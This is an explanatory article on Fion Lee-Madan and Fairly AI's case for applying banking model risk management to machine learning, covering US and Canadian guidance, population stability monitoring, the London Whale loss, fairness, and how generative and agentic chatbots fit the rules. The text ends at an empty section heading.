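# Fion Lee-Madan on AI model risk management in financial services

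## Fion Lee-Madan and the practice of model risk management

Fion Lee-Madan is a software executive and a co-founder of Fairly AI, a Canadian company, now called Asenion, that sells software for checking and controlling AI systems. Banks were doing similar work on their own quantitative models well before the current wave of AI. They call it model risk management, meaning the policies, checks and records an institution uses to find and limit the harm from wrong or misused models. Fairly AI argues that the same discipline suits machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, and that companies outside finance should adopt it.

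### Career and company

Lee-Madan came to AI governance through business software and investing. According to the notes for her 2021 episode of Finclusive's podcast, *Building Fair and Responsible AI Solutions*, she was a technical and business leader at ATG, an e-commerce software firm, before, during and after Oracle bought it. She gained experience in late-stage investing, became interested in younger companies and joined Founder Institute, a startup accelerator, where she met David Van Bruwaene. The two launched Fairly AI in April 2020. MWC Barcelona, a mobile industry trade fair, described her as the company's technical co-founder, with two decades of experience building software.

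According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the company grew out of a research project that began in 2015 and drew on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science. Van Bruwaene, who became chief executive, had studied ethics and logic and had run an AI startup, ViSR, before another firm bought it in 2018. Lee-Madan became chief operating officer. The company set up in Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, with the goal of becoming "the go to for AI model risk management", in the words of Retail Banker International's *AI fairness in banking*.

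Its software lets a client apply policies and controls to an AI model from early in development for as long as the model is in use. In an early joint interview with Founder Institute, the founders described bringing people, process and technology into "a single view" so that a client's lawyers and risk staff would have an audit trail of everything done to a system.

Fairly AI later bought anch.AI, a Swedish firm that assesses AI systems for legal and ethical risk, and renamed itself Asenion, after Isaac Asimov's "three laws of robotics". The company's announcement, *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*, which the investment firm Benhamou Global Ventures reposted, gives Lee-Madan's title as Head of Strategic Partnerships. In her only quote there, she makes a sales claim that companies using the product can get "up to 45%" more AI models into production.

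### What Lee-Madan has said

Her fullest statements come from an interview with BetaKit around spring 2023, shortly after Canada's privacy commissioner had opened an investigation into ChatGPT. "AI innovation is just outpacing risk and compliance," she said, and called the situation "a ticking time bomb". By her count, more than 3,000 AI guideline principles had appeared since 2017. She also said that AI amplifies the biases in the historical data it learns from, and that the technology's problems were accelerating as a result. Retail Banker International similarly reported Van Bruwaene as saying that governance, risk and compliance were playing catch-up.

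Lee-Madan told BetaKit that Fairly AI, a compliance company, was "not here to stop or slow down innovation" but to "help accelerate the safe adoption of AI". The company had just raised 2.2 million Canadian dollars and meant to spend it on sales and marketing. She took the growing number of competitors as a sign that there was "money to be made".

The other sources give less detail. On the 2021 podcast she discussed how Fairly AI closes the gap between data scientists and non-technical decision makers, though that wording is Finclusive's. In May 2024 she gave an online talk to startups, Founder Institute's *How to Quickly Establish Safe, Reliable, and Compliant AI Startups* (2024). The organisers promised real cases and advice on building safe AI faster, which fits what she had told BetaKit, but no account of the talk has turned up.

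Lee-Madan is not on record about the rules that banks follow, including SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk, and Guideline E-23, its counterpart from Canada's federal financial regulator. She is also not on record about insurers or models that banks buy from vendors.

The company, Fairly AI, makes the detailed argument in a 2022 white paper, *The Three Lines of Defense Against Model Risk*, which urges other industries to learn from banks. Fairly AI holds the copyright, and the text names no author. Its list of publications consists of two papers by Jon Hill, a specialist in model risk, and a footnote links to his seminar on the history of the subject. The paper ends by inviting readers to ask how Fairly AI's product can help. Its claims are therefore the company's, or Hill's where the text cites him, and the company sells software for the work that the paper recommends.

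### Models and model risk

Suppose a bank wants to know which loan applicants are likely to default. Its analysts use records of past loans to work out how income, existing debts and repayment history were related to default, and turn the pattern into a formula. The formula estimates each new applicant's probability of defaulting within two years, which a loan officer sees as a score.

The formula is a model under SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". It divides a model into three components: input, processing and reporting. In the loan example, the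 input is the applicant's data and any assumptions about it, the processing component is the formula, and the reporting component is the score on the officer's screen. A method that relies partly or wholly on expert judgment also counts as a model if its output is quantitative.

Regulators differ on what counts as a model. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods and requires only that a model process data "to generate results". In 2026, the US agencies limited the term to "complex" methods and excluded simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A loan-scoring formula fitted to past data would probably count under all three definitions.

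In the 2011 text, model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports". The harm may be a financial loss, a bad business decision or damage to the bank's reputation, and it has two main sources.

One is error, as when the analysts mix monthly incomes with yearly ones, or fit the formula only to loans from boom years, when few people defaulted. Such mistakes can enter anywhere from the design to the code, and a good formula will still give bad scores if its data are bad.

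The other is misuse of a model that may itself be sound. For example, the bank might build its formula on salaried borrowers and then, to save time, use it for people who run their own businesses. The calculation would still be correct, but the scores would no longer mean what the loan officer thinks they mean. A bank can also misuse a model without deciding to, because the market or its customers' behaviour has changed since the analysts collected their data. Specialists call this kind of change "drift".

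The cause of a run of bad loans may be far from obvious. Fairly AI says in the white paper that the bank must first find out whether the model was flawed, the model received faulty data, or someone misapplied a valid model.

The Federal Reserve and OCC expected model risk to grow with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and its possible impact. They also told banks to consider their models together. If a bank's loan score and the model that sets its loss reserves both rely on the same credit records, one fault in those records can make the bank lend too freely and set aside too little.

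### Why US regulators issued SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued the guidance on 4 April 2011. The Federal Reserve published the text as letter SR 11-7, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2011-12. Earlier publications, including an OCC bulletin of May 2000, had dealt mostly with validation, which means checking, independently of the developers, that a model is sound and fit for its intended use. In its covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve described the expansion of scope beyond validation as the most important change.

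The agencies' other stated reason was that banks were using models more widely, for more complex products and for ambitious tasks such as measuring risk across a whole institution. New capital rules had pushed banks further in that direction. The agencies don't mention the 2008 financial crisis, which a reader might expect to come first among their reasons. They do warn that validation matters in good times, when estimates of possible loss "can become overly optimistic".

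SR 11-7 stayed in place for fifteen years. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of the ideas described below.

### What the guidance asked of banks

The 2011 text has three main parts: development and use, validation, and governance. The principle of effective challenge applies to all three. The Federal Reserve and OCC defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence, and the loan model shows how each can fail. A reviewer whose bonus rises with the number of loans has little reason to find fault. A reviewer who cannot follow the statistics will miss important faults, and one whose report the head of lending can ignore cannot ensure that the model is changed.

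Development starts with a clear statement of the model's purpose. The developers then have to show that their data suit that purpose, compare their method with alternatives, and test the model under unusual conditions, including extreme inputs, to find where it stops working. They must also document all this well enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates and what its limits are.

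People who use a model every day can offer useful criticism, but the agencies did not want banks to rely on it because users are less likely to question a result that favours them. A lending manager with a sales target will complain when good customers are rejected because of their scores, but may never notice when bad ones are approved.

The first of validation's three elements is a review of the model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, its assumptions and the evidence behind its choice of variables. The second is ongoing monitoring once the model is in use. Validators check that the incoming data are still accurate, compare the results with those of other models, and review overrides, the cases in which loan officers set the model's score aside. If officers often overrule the score, or their own judgment consistently does better, the model probably needs rebuilding.

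The remaining element, outcomes analysis, compares what the model predicted with what happened. If the bank's formula gives 10,000 loans an average default probability of 3%, the bank expects 300 defaults. If the loans fail independently, chance alone would rarely move the total outside a range of about 267 to 333. If 450 borrowers default, the validators have to find out why. The formula may omit something important, such as local unemployment, or it may combine the right factors in the wrong way. The validators also cannot rule out chance, because loans do not fail independently. A recession hits many borrowers at once, which makes the true range wider than this calculation suggests. The agencies cautioned that such tests are not mechanical and do not always give a clear answer.

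Another difficulty is that a two-year prediction takes two years to check, so the guidance recommended early-warning measures alongside the full test. For the loan model, the bank could count missed payments in the first few months. The guidance also called for a review of every model at least once a year.

The rest is governance, which consists of policies that the board or its delegates approve, a list of all the bank's models with their purposes and restrictions, and named people with authority to limit a model's use. The agencies scaled all of this to the bank, so a community bank with a few simple models could do much less than a large bank that relies on models for its main decisions.

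### Who does what

Banks usually divide these duties among three groups, which they call the three lines of defense. Fairly AI describes this arrangement in the white paper.

The lending business is the first line. It decides that it needs a loan score, and its developers build and test the model. A designated owner is responsible for the model's performance and proper use. The loan officers who rely on the scores are also part of the first line.

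Before the model goes into use, the model risk managers, who form the second line, validate it, add it to the bank's list of models and rate its risk, commonly as high, medium or low. If they find that the developers used only data from boom years, they can send the model back or restrict it, for instance to small loans, until the developers have fixed the problem. They normally report, through their own managers, to the bank's chief risk officer. This works well enough for a loan score built by the lending business, but it is more awkward when the chief risk officer's own department develops the model, because builders and checkers then share a boss. According to Fairly AI, many leading banks have responded by appointing a chief model risk officer to whom all the checkers report.

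Internal audit, the third line, answers to the board's audit committee. Auditors review the validation of the loan model rather than repeating it. They check whether it was done on time, whether the validators had the skill and standing to object, and whether the lending business kept to the limits the validators set.

Fairly AI presents three independent lines of defense as a requirement of SR 11-7, though the white paper acknowledges that the phrase "line of defense" does not appear in the guidance. The Federal Reserve and OCC were less strict. They wanted validators to be independent and internal audit to judge the whole system, but they spoke of ownership, controls and compliance, and accepted that banks could assign those roles in several ways. They allowed developers to do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further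 checks. They wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and proposed to judge it by what the reviewers did and whether the bank acted on their work.

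## The case for managing machine learning as banks manage other models

According to Fairly AI, leading banks began to use machine learning widely around 2015, about four years after SR 11-7 came out. The company argues in its 2022 white paper that the guidance's basic duties still apply to machine learning models, though the methods of developing and testing them have to change.

Part of the case, as Fairly AI points out, is that the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote guidance that describes what a bank should achieve and leaves it to choose the means. A rule that prescribed one statistical test would have become outdated. Suppose the bank from the earlier example replaces its loan formula with a machine learning system that uses several hundred facts about each applicant. Its managers still need to know whether the system has defects, whether those defects have led to bad decisions, who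 is responsible for them and how much damage they did. The company regards these as the minimum concerns for any class of model, whether people wrote its rules or software derived them from data.

The white paper also notes that a model is useful because it simplifies, and that every simplification is an assumption that can fail. Its examples include the beliefs that housing prices always rise and that interest rates never fall below zero. Machine learning also relies on such assumptions. The new loan system depends on future borrowers behaving like past ones, and a reviewer can easily overlook this assumption because no analyst had to write it down.

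Fairly AI says that everyone who deals with a model owns some of its risk. Owners are responsible for defects, and users are responsible for misapplying the model. Machine learning can make the two hard to tell apart. If the loan system fails on self-employed applicants because its training data included few of them, the owner can blame the loan officers for using it on those applicants, and the loan officers can blame the owner for the defect. A written statement of what the model is for would settle most of that dispute in advance.

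### The steps

The white paper's plan for setting up the practice starts with an inventory, since a bank cannot check a model it does not know it has. Staff sort the firm's quantitative software into true models, "near-models" and tools. The loan system is clearly a model, and a spreadsheet that adds up monthly repayments is a tool. Fairly AI lets each firm decide where the boundary between models and tools lies. The firm gives every true model an identification number that it never reuses, so an old validation report cannot be attached to the wrong model.

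The firm then ranks its models by risk. Fairly AI recommends considering each model's complexity, its materiality (how much depends on it) and its links to other models. A loan score that also feeds the bank's estimate of future losses would rank above an identical score that feeds nothing else. Fairly AI also says that such links make the consequences of unmanaged model risk grow "at exponential rates", but it gives no figures.

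Developers and validators each use their own standard template to document a model's purpose and design. The developers may also build a rival model, known as a challenger, to see whether the one they intend to use performs better. The second line then validates the model independently, in line with SR 11-7.

According to the white paper, after a validated model is approved, technical staff typically rewrite it in a faster programming language before the business starts using it. The rewritten version scores real applicants, so somebody has to confirm that it gives the same answers as the version the validators reviewed.

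Once the model is in use, the second line monitors it and combines the individual risk ratings into totals for each business unit and the whole firm. The board's risk committee receives a summary, often as a colour-coded "heat map", because senior managers may have little time for technical detail. Fairly AI wants boards to give model risk the same attention as market, credit, operational and liquidity risk.

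Fairly AI admits that firms may struggle to obtain the resources this takes: data for validation, qualified people for the second and third lines, and technical staff to build the supporting systems. Large banks have had years to assemble these, but a retailer or hospital that took the company's advice would probably have to create a second line from nothing.

### What machine learning makes harder

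Machine learning models are often opaque, meaning that nobody can easily explain how their inputs lead to their outputs. Of the difficulties that Fairly AI describes, this is the most serious for its argument, because effective challenge is harder when reviewers cannot follow how a model produces its output. They can still test it on thousands of cases and look for odd results, but may not learn what causes them or where else to look. The model may also have picked up a pattern in the data that has no causal connection with default. The company says such faults are much harder to find than a wrong variable or a mistake in units.

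Banks can reduce the problem when they build the model. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, draw on more than a decade of practice under SR 11-7 and recommend inputs with a clear meaning, such as the ratio of debt to income. They also favour inputs that consistently move the result in one direction. If higher income always improves a loan score, other things being equal, a validator can test for exceptions and a loan officer can explain the result to a customer. Their scheme keeps the three elements of validation in SR 11-7 but uses newer tests for each, which is similar to what Fairly AI proposes.

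The second difficulty is stability, since drift can weaken a model that once worked well. The other difficulties concern the data. Past lending records may carry old biases, and machine learning systems can take in large amounts of "alternative" data from outside the usual credit records without anyone having established where it came from or whether it is reliable.

Fairly AI therefore sets out what each line of defense must show bank examiners about data quality. Developers must show that they have reviewed every alternative data source and attest that each is good enough for the model. Model risk managers must show that they independently reviewed and challenged the developers' assessment. Internal auditors must show that they did the same with the work of both groups.

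Sudjianto and Zhang describe what such a review involves, which the white paper does not. Analysts look for missing values and decide whether to fill them in or drop the records. They compare the data with trusted outside sources, check that dates and units follow one format, and set automatic rules that flag impossible entries, such as a negative credit score. A person needs to review extreme values, because an income fifty times the average may be a typing error or may belong to a very rich applicant. These checks catch bad entries but are less helpful with a supplier's data when the bank does not know how the supplier collected them.

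### Monitoring a credit model

Because defaults take time to appear, many lenders also track changes in their applicants with a measure called the population stability index. It compares the mix of people a model scores now with the mix when the model was developed.

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Fairly AI. When the bank built its model, it divided applicants into five score bands with 20% in each. Recent applicants fall into the same bands, from lowest score to highest, in shares of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. For each band, an analyst subtracts the old share (q) from the new one (p), multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of p divided by q, and adds up the results:

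PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

| Score band | Share at development | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 20% | 10% | 0.0693 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0.0000 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| 5 (highest) | 20% | 30% | 0.0405 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1354 |

A band adds to the index whether its share has grown or shrunk, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out. The index is zero when the two populations are identical.

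*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary thresholds as 0.1 and 0.25. Analysts treat the population as stable below 0.1 and the change as substantial above 0.25, so at 0.135 the bank should look into the cause. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) sets stricter thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, under which the same result calls for recalibrating the model.

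Neither set of thresholds accounts for sample size. By a standard statistical approximation, a sample of 50 applicants from an unchanged population would give an index above about 0.19 one time in twenty, so 0.135 could easily be chance. With 10,000 applicants, the equivalent figure is about 0.001. At that size, a formal significance test would flag changes too small to matter, so du Pisanie and colleagues have reservations about both approaches.

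The index also does not measure whether borrowers repaid. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 10%, 6%, 3%, 2% and 1% for the five bands. The shift towards higher scores lowers the average prediction from 4.4% to 3.3%. If each band defaults at its predicted rate, the model is as accurate as before and the bank has attracted safer customers. In a recession, default rates might double in every band while the mix of applicants stays the same. The index would then be zero even though the model's predictions were badly wrong.

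The index can move even when the applicants have not really changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a warning sign. If a new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's record for advertising, each person gains an enquiry and appears riskier. The bank would have to investigate to find out why the index had moved.

Real lending data are similarly ambiguous. *CredWise* (2026) compares loans from 2007 to 2016 with later ones. The index for the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018, while the index for annual income stayed below 0.01. The paper cautions that these shifts do not by themselves establish that a model has got worse.

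The bank needs outcomes to find that out, and even then a single measure can mislead. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained several models on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on its loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers well, and models trained on the 2016 loans did only slightly better, but the original models' predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes. A bank that used the model only to pick its safest applicants might not have noticed, but one that used the probabilities to set interest rates would have mispriced its loans.

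Applying the same adjustment to every prediction, on a logarithmic scale, removed most of the mismatch. This suggests the bank could have corrected the model without rebuilding it, although Shoeibi and colleagues could not identify the cause. They also planted artificial changes in the data to check their tests. The tests detected only the larger changes, so they may have missed subtler damage to the models.

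Sudjianto and Zhang offer a way to tell whether the mix of applicants has changed or whether their characteristics now relate differently to default. For each new borrower, analysts find the most similar borrowers in the original data and compare the model's errors on the two groups. If the errors are alike, the model still works for this kind of borrower, and any overall decline in performance probably comes from a different mix of people. If the errors differ, similar people are now behaving differently and the model needs new data. The method suits machine learning because analysts can use it without reading the model's internal rules, but it depends on a sensible definition of "similar".

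### The London Whale

Fairly AI's main example of what goes wrong without such controls is JPMorgan's 2012 loss, known as the London Whale. It cost the bank $6.2 billion in trading losses and another $900 million in fines, according to the white paper. Fairly AI says a flawed risk model, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, was central to the losses, and that poor management and overreaching traders made them worse.

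The findings in the official account, the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), however, discuss the bank's value-at-risk model and do not mention the Comprehensive Risk Measure. JPMorgan accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. A value-at-risk model estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a given period at a chosen level of confidence. A daily figure of $100 million at 99% means losses should stay below $100 million on 99 days out of 100.

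In early 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office was trading credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the credit of other borrowers. Its measured risk rose above the bank's limits. That same quarter the bank brought in a new value-at-risk model that gave much lower figures, but it kept the old limits, so the office could keep adding risk without breaching them. To use invented numbers, if the limit is 95 and the new model cuts a position's measured risk from 100 to 60, the traders can enlarge the position by more than half before reaching the limit.

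The OCC described a failure that was partly in how the bank used the new model, which SR 11-7 also counts as model risk. It did not say that the model contained a mathematical error. It found the bank's model risk management inadequate, along with its oversight of the trading, risk management, valuation checks and internal audit. Better validation might have exposed the mismatch between the model and the limits, but it would have had to work alongside several other failing controls.

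The OCC published the guidance in April 2011, so JPMorgan was already subject to it when the losses began. This is awkward for Fairly AI, because skeptics can reasonably ask what model risk management achieved.

A defender would reply that guidance works only where a bank applies it, and the order partly supports this. The OCC responded by telling JPMorgan to comply with the existing bulletin. It required the bank to track all models subject to the guidance, rank them by risk, document them on standard templates and keep staff from using unapproved ones improperly. The bank also had to give reviewers explicit authority to challenge developers, and any material change in a model's method would need a documented update or a new independent review. Fairly AI's plan includes most of these requirements.

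The problem with this reply is that if every failure counts as a failure to apply the guidance, no failure can count against it. Comparing losses at banks that applied the guidance well and badly would be more informative, but Fairly AI provides no such comparison. It does observe that firms receive "little or no credit" for the modelling disasters they prevent. That is a reasonable warning against judging the practice by its scandals, but it also means that the benefits remain largely unmeasured. The London Whale case is good evidence that a large bank can suffer when it has written rules and weak controls. It is weak evidence about machine learning, because the dispute over JPMorgan's models was not about that technology.

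The evidence for other industries is even weaker. The white paper cites two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as failures of model risk management, but it doesn't identify the model at fault or explain how a bank's methods would have caught the problem.

### Bias as a model risk

A model can pass every accuracy test and still be unfair. Suppose people in one neighbourhood defaulted more often because lenders had offered them worse terms. A model trained on those records may predict defaults there correctly and turn residents away, including those who would have repaid. Removing ethnicity from the data may not help, since a postcode or surname can stand in for it.

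Fairly AI treats this as part of model risk and says it matters more for machine learning than for traditional pricing models, because the software can find subtle correlations that human reviewers miss. It describes a large commercial bank whose credit models reflected bias against applicants from certain areas and those with Hispanic-sounding surnames, which led to fines and dismissals. The company names neither the bank nor the regulator, so readers cannot check the story.

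The white paper describes three stages at which developers can intervene. They can alter the training data, for instance by giving more weight to an underrepresented group, change the learning process to penalise unequal results, or adjust the predictions afterwards. Each requires deciding what fairness means. Fairly AI acknowledges that fairness has no single definition and then uses "fair" to mean "unbiased", which does not settle the difficult question of which definition to use. A bank could approve the same share of applicants from two groups or hold everyone to the same predicted default rate, but it usually cannot do both when the groups' recorded default rates differ.

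The stability index formula can at least reveal where predictive power and fairness conflict. Sudjianto and Burakov show that it measures an input's predictive power when analysts use it to compare borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted. If they compare members of a legally protected group with everyone else, it measures how strongly the input differs between those groups. A postcode might score highly on both. The bank would then know how much predictive power it could lose by dropping the postcode, but it would still have to decide whether the gain in fairness was worth the loss.

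Canadian insurers face the same problem as they prepare for Guideline E-23. In *Operationalizing Canada's Federal Guideline OSFI E-23*, written for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Frederick Au explains that federal supervisors used to oversee insurers' soundness while provincial regulators oversaw the treatment of customers, so validators could concentrate on whether a model predicted well. Au argues that under E-23 a predictive model with unexplained disparities "may represent a model risk event".

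One of Au's examples is car insurance that charges more for driving late at night. The higher price may reflect a real danger, because drivers are tired and see less well, but it may also fall hardest on low-income shift workers. In addition to the usual check of whether the variable improves the prediction, Au wants actuaries to test whether it reflects the risk of the driving or the social position of the driver, and to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

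He would not apply the full set of tests to every model. A fraud model that blocks some applicants from getting an online quote needs close examination because it may keep people from getting insurance they are legally required to buy. A model that decides which claims get instant approval needs lighter checks. One that estimates an insurer's total reserves needs no fairness test because it makes no decisions about individuals. Insurers should also watch for "fairness drift", when a model that treated groups acceptably in testing stops doing so in use.

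Not every part of the banking approach works for bias, though. Model risk managers routinely accept some remaining risk. Even the OCC's order let JPMorgan use a disapproved model if a senior official authorised it in writing under a documented exception process. Au says insurers cannot formally accept a breach of the rules on fair treatment in the same way. If a model still disadvantages a protected group after the developers have tried to fix it, he wants senior management and lawyers to establish that the insurer has a legal defence before anyone uses the model.

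## Whether the same rules should cover generative AI

The loan models in Fairly AI's argument produce numbers that a bank can later compare with what borrowers did. Suppose the bank adds a chatbot to its app. The chatbot runs on a large language model, software that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A customer asks what the bank charges for using a card abroad, and the chatbot replies with a paragraph.

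Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text or images. A bank's generative AI chatbot is also agentic AI if it can carry out tasks, such as freezing a lost card or refunding a fee. US bank regulators excluded both kinds of AI from the model risk guidance they issued in April 2026. Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, defined a model broadly enough to include them.

### Why a chatbot is hard to validate

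Validators count defaults to check a loan score. They can't check a chatbot this way, because a question about card fees has many acceptable answers, and a well-written answer may still omit a fee that matters to the customer. Somebody has to review each answer, and reviewers make mistakes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and reviewers reject 95% of the wrong answers but also 5% of the good ones. They will reject 190 wrong answers and 490 good ones. Nearly three-quarters of the rejected answers will have been fine, and the chatbot's error rate will appear to be 6.8% when it is really 2%.

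The chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time, because such systems usually choose their words partly at random. A validator who runs a loan formula twice on the same applicant expects the same score. If the chatbot gets a question wrong 5% of the time, a validator who asks it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no mistake at all. The validator would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Developers can reduce the randomness by making the system always pick the most likely next word, but a customer who phrases the question differently may still get a different answer.

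Rare errors matter more when a system answers many questions. If validators check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. For a chatbot that handles 100,000 questions a month, an error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 wrong answers a month.

Customers also decide what they use the chatbot for. The bank can restrict its loan score to salaried borrowers, but it cannot stop somebody from asking a card-fee chatbot whether to cash in a pension. Customers can misuse even a sound chatbot this way, so validators have to test it outside its intended use as well as within it.

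Agents add the risk of a wrong action. A task may take many steps, such as finding the account, reading the fee rules, checking the customer's history and issuing the refund. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time. A loan officer can ignore a model's bad score, but once an agent has sent money to the wrong account, the bank may not get it back.

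Some of the older practices still work well. The bank can write down what the chatbot is for, check its answers on fees against the published price list, ask independent staff to try to make it fail, and read samples of real conversations. Outcomes analysis needs the most rethinking, because the bank has to decide what counts as a good answer and then find a reliable way to recognise one.

### The US guidance and its exclusion

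The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued their guidance jointly on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13 and the FDIC calls it FIL-15-2026, according to the consulting firm Charles River Associates in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The agencies' approach centres on materiality, which depends on a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business its output affects. A loan score that drives most of the bank's lending would rank high on both. For a model it judges immaterial, the bank may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it more material.

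The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also relaxed several earlier expectations. They no longer expect every model to be reviewed yearly, and the timing now depends on the model. Validation should generally come before first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before it is validated, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. They also recognise that comparing a model with others, or using tools that help explain its results, may be more practical than examining its theory. This helps with machine learning models, which may have little theory to examine.

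A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from the guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the scope, and the only reason they give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." The footnote keeps other AI within the scope, so the bank's machine learning loan system is still covered but its chatbot is not.

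The chatbot might have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote, because a model still has to produce "quantitative estimates". A language model calculates probabilities for possible next words, but the customer receives text. The agencies also now define model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences". Their 2011 definition included damage to a bank's reputation, which is one of the more likely results of a chatbot that insults or misleads people.

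The footnote makes more difference when a language model produces a number. If the bank used one to rate loan applications from 1 to 100, the rating would look much like a conventional credit score, but the model would be out of scope. The bank might also use a language model to extract applicants' incomes from their payslips for its loan formula. The guidance would not require validators to validate the language model, but they would still need to assess the quality of the formula's inputs, including those incomes.

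Banks still have to manage these systems despite the exclusion. The agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic tools remain subject to the general expectations that apply to banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, Reuters, 2026) reports that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI in October, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

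### What the US agencies have done since

According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned in April to ask the public "in the near future" for information about model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. On 9 July CRA still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies had published it by early December 2026.

Meanwhile, on 4 November, the OCC acted alone and issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the US administration's new name for AI in general, but the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already applies to other forms of AI. The framework therefore fills part of the gap, though only for examiners at one of the three agencies. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank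 Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it.

The framework ranks uses of AI by risk. Examiners can consider the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. In the April guidance, by contrast, the agencies first ask what kind of method a system uses. They exclude software that follows fixed rules, and that exclusion could cover the risky agent in the OCC's example.

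According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC also considers some principles of model risk management potentially useful for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Banks may need to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work because the systems change quickly and their outputs vary. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For the chatbot, this would mean looking for the few dangerous answers among thousands of harmless ones, because an average error rate would hide them.

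### The Canadian approach

OSFI published the new version of Guideline E-23 on 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to the Canadian law firm Deeth Williams Wall. The new one drops that limit and includes AI methods. OSFI's definition of AI includes systems that generate "content" as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions (quoted in Deeth Williams Wall, 2026). A chatbot's answers are content, so the chatbot appears to fall within the guideline.

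Some commenters on the draft guideline wanted a narrower definition of a model, and OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". OSFI explains in its *Backgrounder* that it wanted one set of principles for every type of model, whatever the technology, because institutions are adopting more complex techniques. The guideline does not ban any technique. OSFI also points out that institutions now use models in parts of the business that traditionally did without them, and customer service is a plausible example.

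The guideline applies to all models at all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, although OSFI reconsidered including pension plans.

| | SR 26-2 (United States) | Guideline E-23, new version (Canada) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Banks, mainly those with assets above $30 billion | Federally regulated banks, foreign bank branches, insurers, and trust and loan companies |
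| Definition of a model | A complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | A method that processes input data to generate results, including AI and machine learning |
| Generative and agentic AI | Outside the scope | Within the scope if it meets the definition |
| Legal force | No enforceable standards, and no criticism for non-compliance alone | A statement of the supervisor's expectations |
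| Depth of checking | Depends mainly on materiality | Depends on the model's risk rating |
| Date | Issued 17 April 2026 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |

OSFI also addresses AI risks outside E-23. In July 2026 it published a bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, on what these systems mean for technology, cyber security and operational resilience (an institution's ability to keep working through disruption). OSFI warned that they increase the speed and scale of cyber and operational risks and challenge existing ways of managing risk. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains in *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* that OSFI's guidelines on technology, resilience and outside suppliers already apply to AI, and that institutions should review their compliance with AI in mind.

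The bulletin created no new legal duty, but Fundmore.ai, a software company, argues in *OSFI's Agentic AI Bulletin Is a Checklist Disguised as Guidance* that institutions should read it as a list of questions OSFI is about to ask. Although this is one company's interpretation, it shows why supervised banks in both Canada and the United States can find it hard to tell advice from obligation.

### The chatbot under both systems

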